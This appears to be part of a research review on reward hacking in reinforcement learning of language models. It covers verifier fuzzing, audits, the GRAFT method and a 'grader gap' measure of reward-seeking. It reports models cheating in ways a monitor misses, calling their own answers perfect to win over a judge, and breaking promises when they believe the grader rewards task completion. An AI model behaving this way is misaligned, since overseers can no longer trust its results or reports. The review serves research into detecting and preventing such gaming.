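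In the original example, this is 1/9 × 9, or even odds. Suppose that penalising bad behaviour early in training makes every model pass, so the test becomes useless, but also raises the initial odds of alignment to 2 to 1. A model would then have a 67% chance of being aligned, so training on the test would be better. A test used mainly to decide when to start again is also less useful to developers who can afford only one or two runs.

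Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether training against a detector ruins it. Goodfire's probes still detected false claims after 360 steps of training against them, so the damage isn't inevitable. But in other experiments, penalties taught models to cheat in ways the detector missed. A more direct test would train against one of several detectors and check whether the others still detect the penalised behaviour when it occurs. Until that is done, it seems wise to keep at least one detector out of training, since a developer who trains against all of them has no way to notice that they have stopped working.

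### Independent checks, retraining and audits

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the verifier before training begins, which means feeding it many generated inputs to look for mistakes. Fuzzing can reveal that a verifier accepts a program's printed output as proof that the program works. It seems less suited to finding weaknesses that appear only after a model has adapted to the verifier.

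An independent judge can show when to stop training, but running it at every checkpoint takes a lot of resources. Mahmoud and colleagues found a measure that takes fewer, based on the model's own probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the independent panel's highest score. The weak judge's score kept rising, so it never indicated when to stop.

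Occasional accurate verdicts can also help. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate verifier once every ten steps largely removed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using one every other step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

Another option is to retrain or revise the verifier as new tricks appear, which is also why prover-verifier games include sneaky provers. *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trained models to follow instructions, found that the models sometimes called their own answers perfect to win over the judge. It fine-tuned the judge, added two criteria to check for this behaviour, and reports that these changes fixed the problem. This shows that developers can close a known loophole, but the next one may be harder to spot.

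*Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of criteria at each step, which makes the reward harder to predict and should discourage answers built around a fixed template. It protects less against an answer that fools the judge on every criterion, because that answer gets full marks whichever criteria remain. It also can't penalise faults the rubric doesn't cover.

Human audits provide information that the verifier's verdicts do not. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in its setting, even the complete training record does not help detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted, because accepted mistakes and accepted right answers are both recorded as a 1. It also uses correctness labels from audits of some answers to adjust the training updates, which reduced gaming in simple simulated tasks. In the earlier 99-to-1 example, the trick makes up about 1.1% of accepted answers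 at the start. If auditors can recognise the trick, auditing 100 accepted answers at random would find at least one instance 67% of the time, and auditing 300 would find one 96% of the time.

### Confining detected cheating to removable parameters

A penalty makes the detector part of the reward, so the model gains by fooling it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose a method called GRAFT that leaves the reward alone and uses the detector, or monitor, only to decide which parameters to update. It works as follows:

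1. Add two groups of new neurons to every layer of the model, one to keep and one to discard later.
2. If the monitor does not flag an answer, update both groups.
3. If it flags the answer, update only the neurons to discard, at double strength.
4. In between, train the model with only the neurons to keep, on separate tasks that offer no chance to cheat.
5. After training, remove the other group.

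The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returned both a solution and the code to test it. The model could cheat in three ways, and the monitor detected only one of them. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated on 4.7% of puzzles.

| Training | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| No defence | On most puzzles, in the way the monitor detects |
| Penalty for flagged answers | About 26%, in a way the monitor misses |
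| GRAFT without the monitor | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Nearly zero |

With the penalty, a developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated. GRAFT also raised the share of puzzles solved honestly by about 16 percentage points over the starting model. In a larger test without reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts that included cheating. The resulting model never cheated, even with prompts meant to provoke it, and solved as many problems as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

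GRAFT's monitor has to catch enough of the cheating, because answers with undetected cheating still update the neurons that remain. In the puzzle experiment, the detectable cheat earned full reward, so the model probably had little to gain from developing the others. The method might work much worse if the monitor detected only a cheat that was rare or earned less reward. GRAFT also needs similar tasks that offer no chance to cheat, and designers may not have these for open-ended explanations. In six toy tasks with a very small model, Ward and colleagues had to add a penalty after all, though it applied only to the version without the removable neurons. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, GRAFT did only as well as a simpler method that adds a special instruction to the prompt during training and removes it afterwards.

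### Whether models learn to care about the grader

A model can game a verifier out of habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without any idea of what is judging it. A reward-seeking model instead acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

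Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on made-up articles and papers. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python loops, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. For the other, they implied the reverse. The measure is

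grader gap = share of comprehensions if the grader prefers them − share if the grader prefers loops

If one copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the leadership over the other authority. Setting the two authorities against each other controls for the possibility that the model writes more comprehensions just because it has read about them, since it would then do so in both copies.

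Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from one capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed close to zero. They then tested honesty in a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise. The late checkpoint's choice to keep or break its promise depended strongly on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief affected the early checkpoint's behaviour much less.

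To check the method, they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

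The evidence that training causes reward-seeking still comes mainly from one run of one model. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* notes that these checkpoints had no safety training, and that such training might have strengthened the leadership's side. The commenter also found it odd for a company's leadership to hold firm views on loops, so the model may have had little reason to defer to them. The study measured behaviour and did not identify anything inside the model that represents the grader.

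If the result holds more widely, it matters for explanations as well as honesty. A model that shows its working because it predicts that a grader will reward it may stop when it predicts no grading. A test that the model identifies as a test would not reveal this change.
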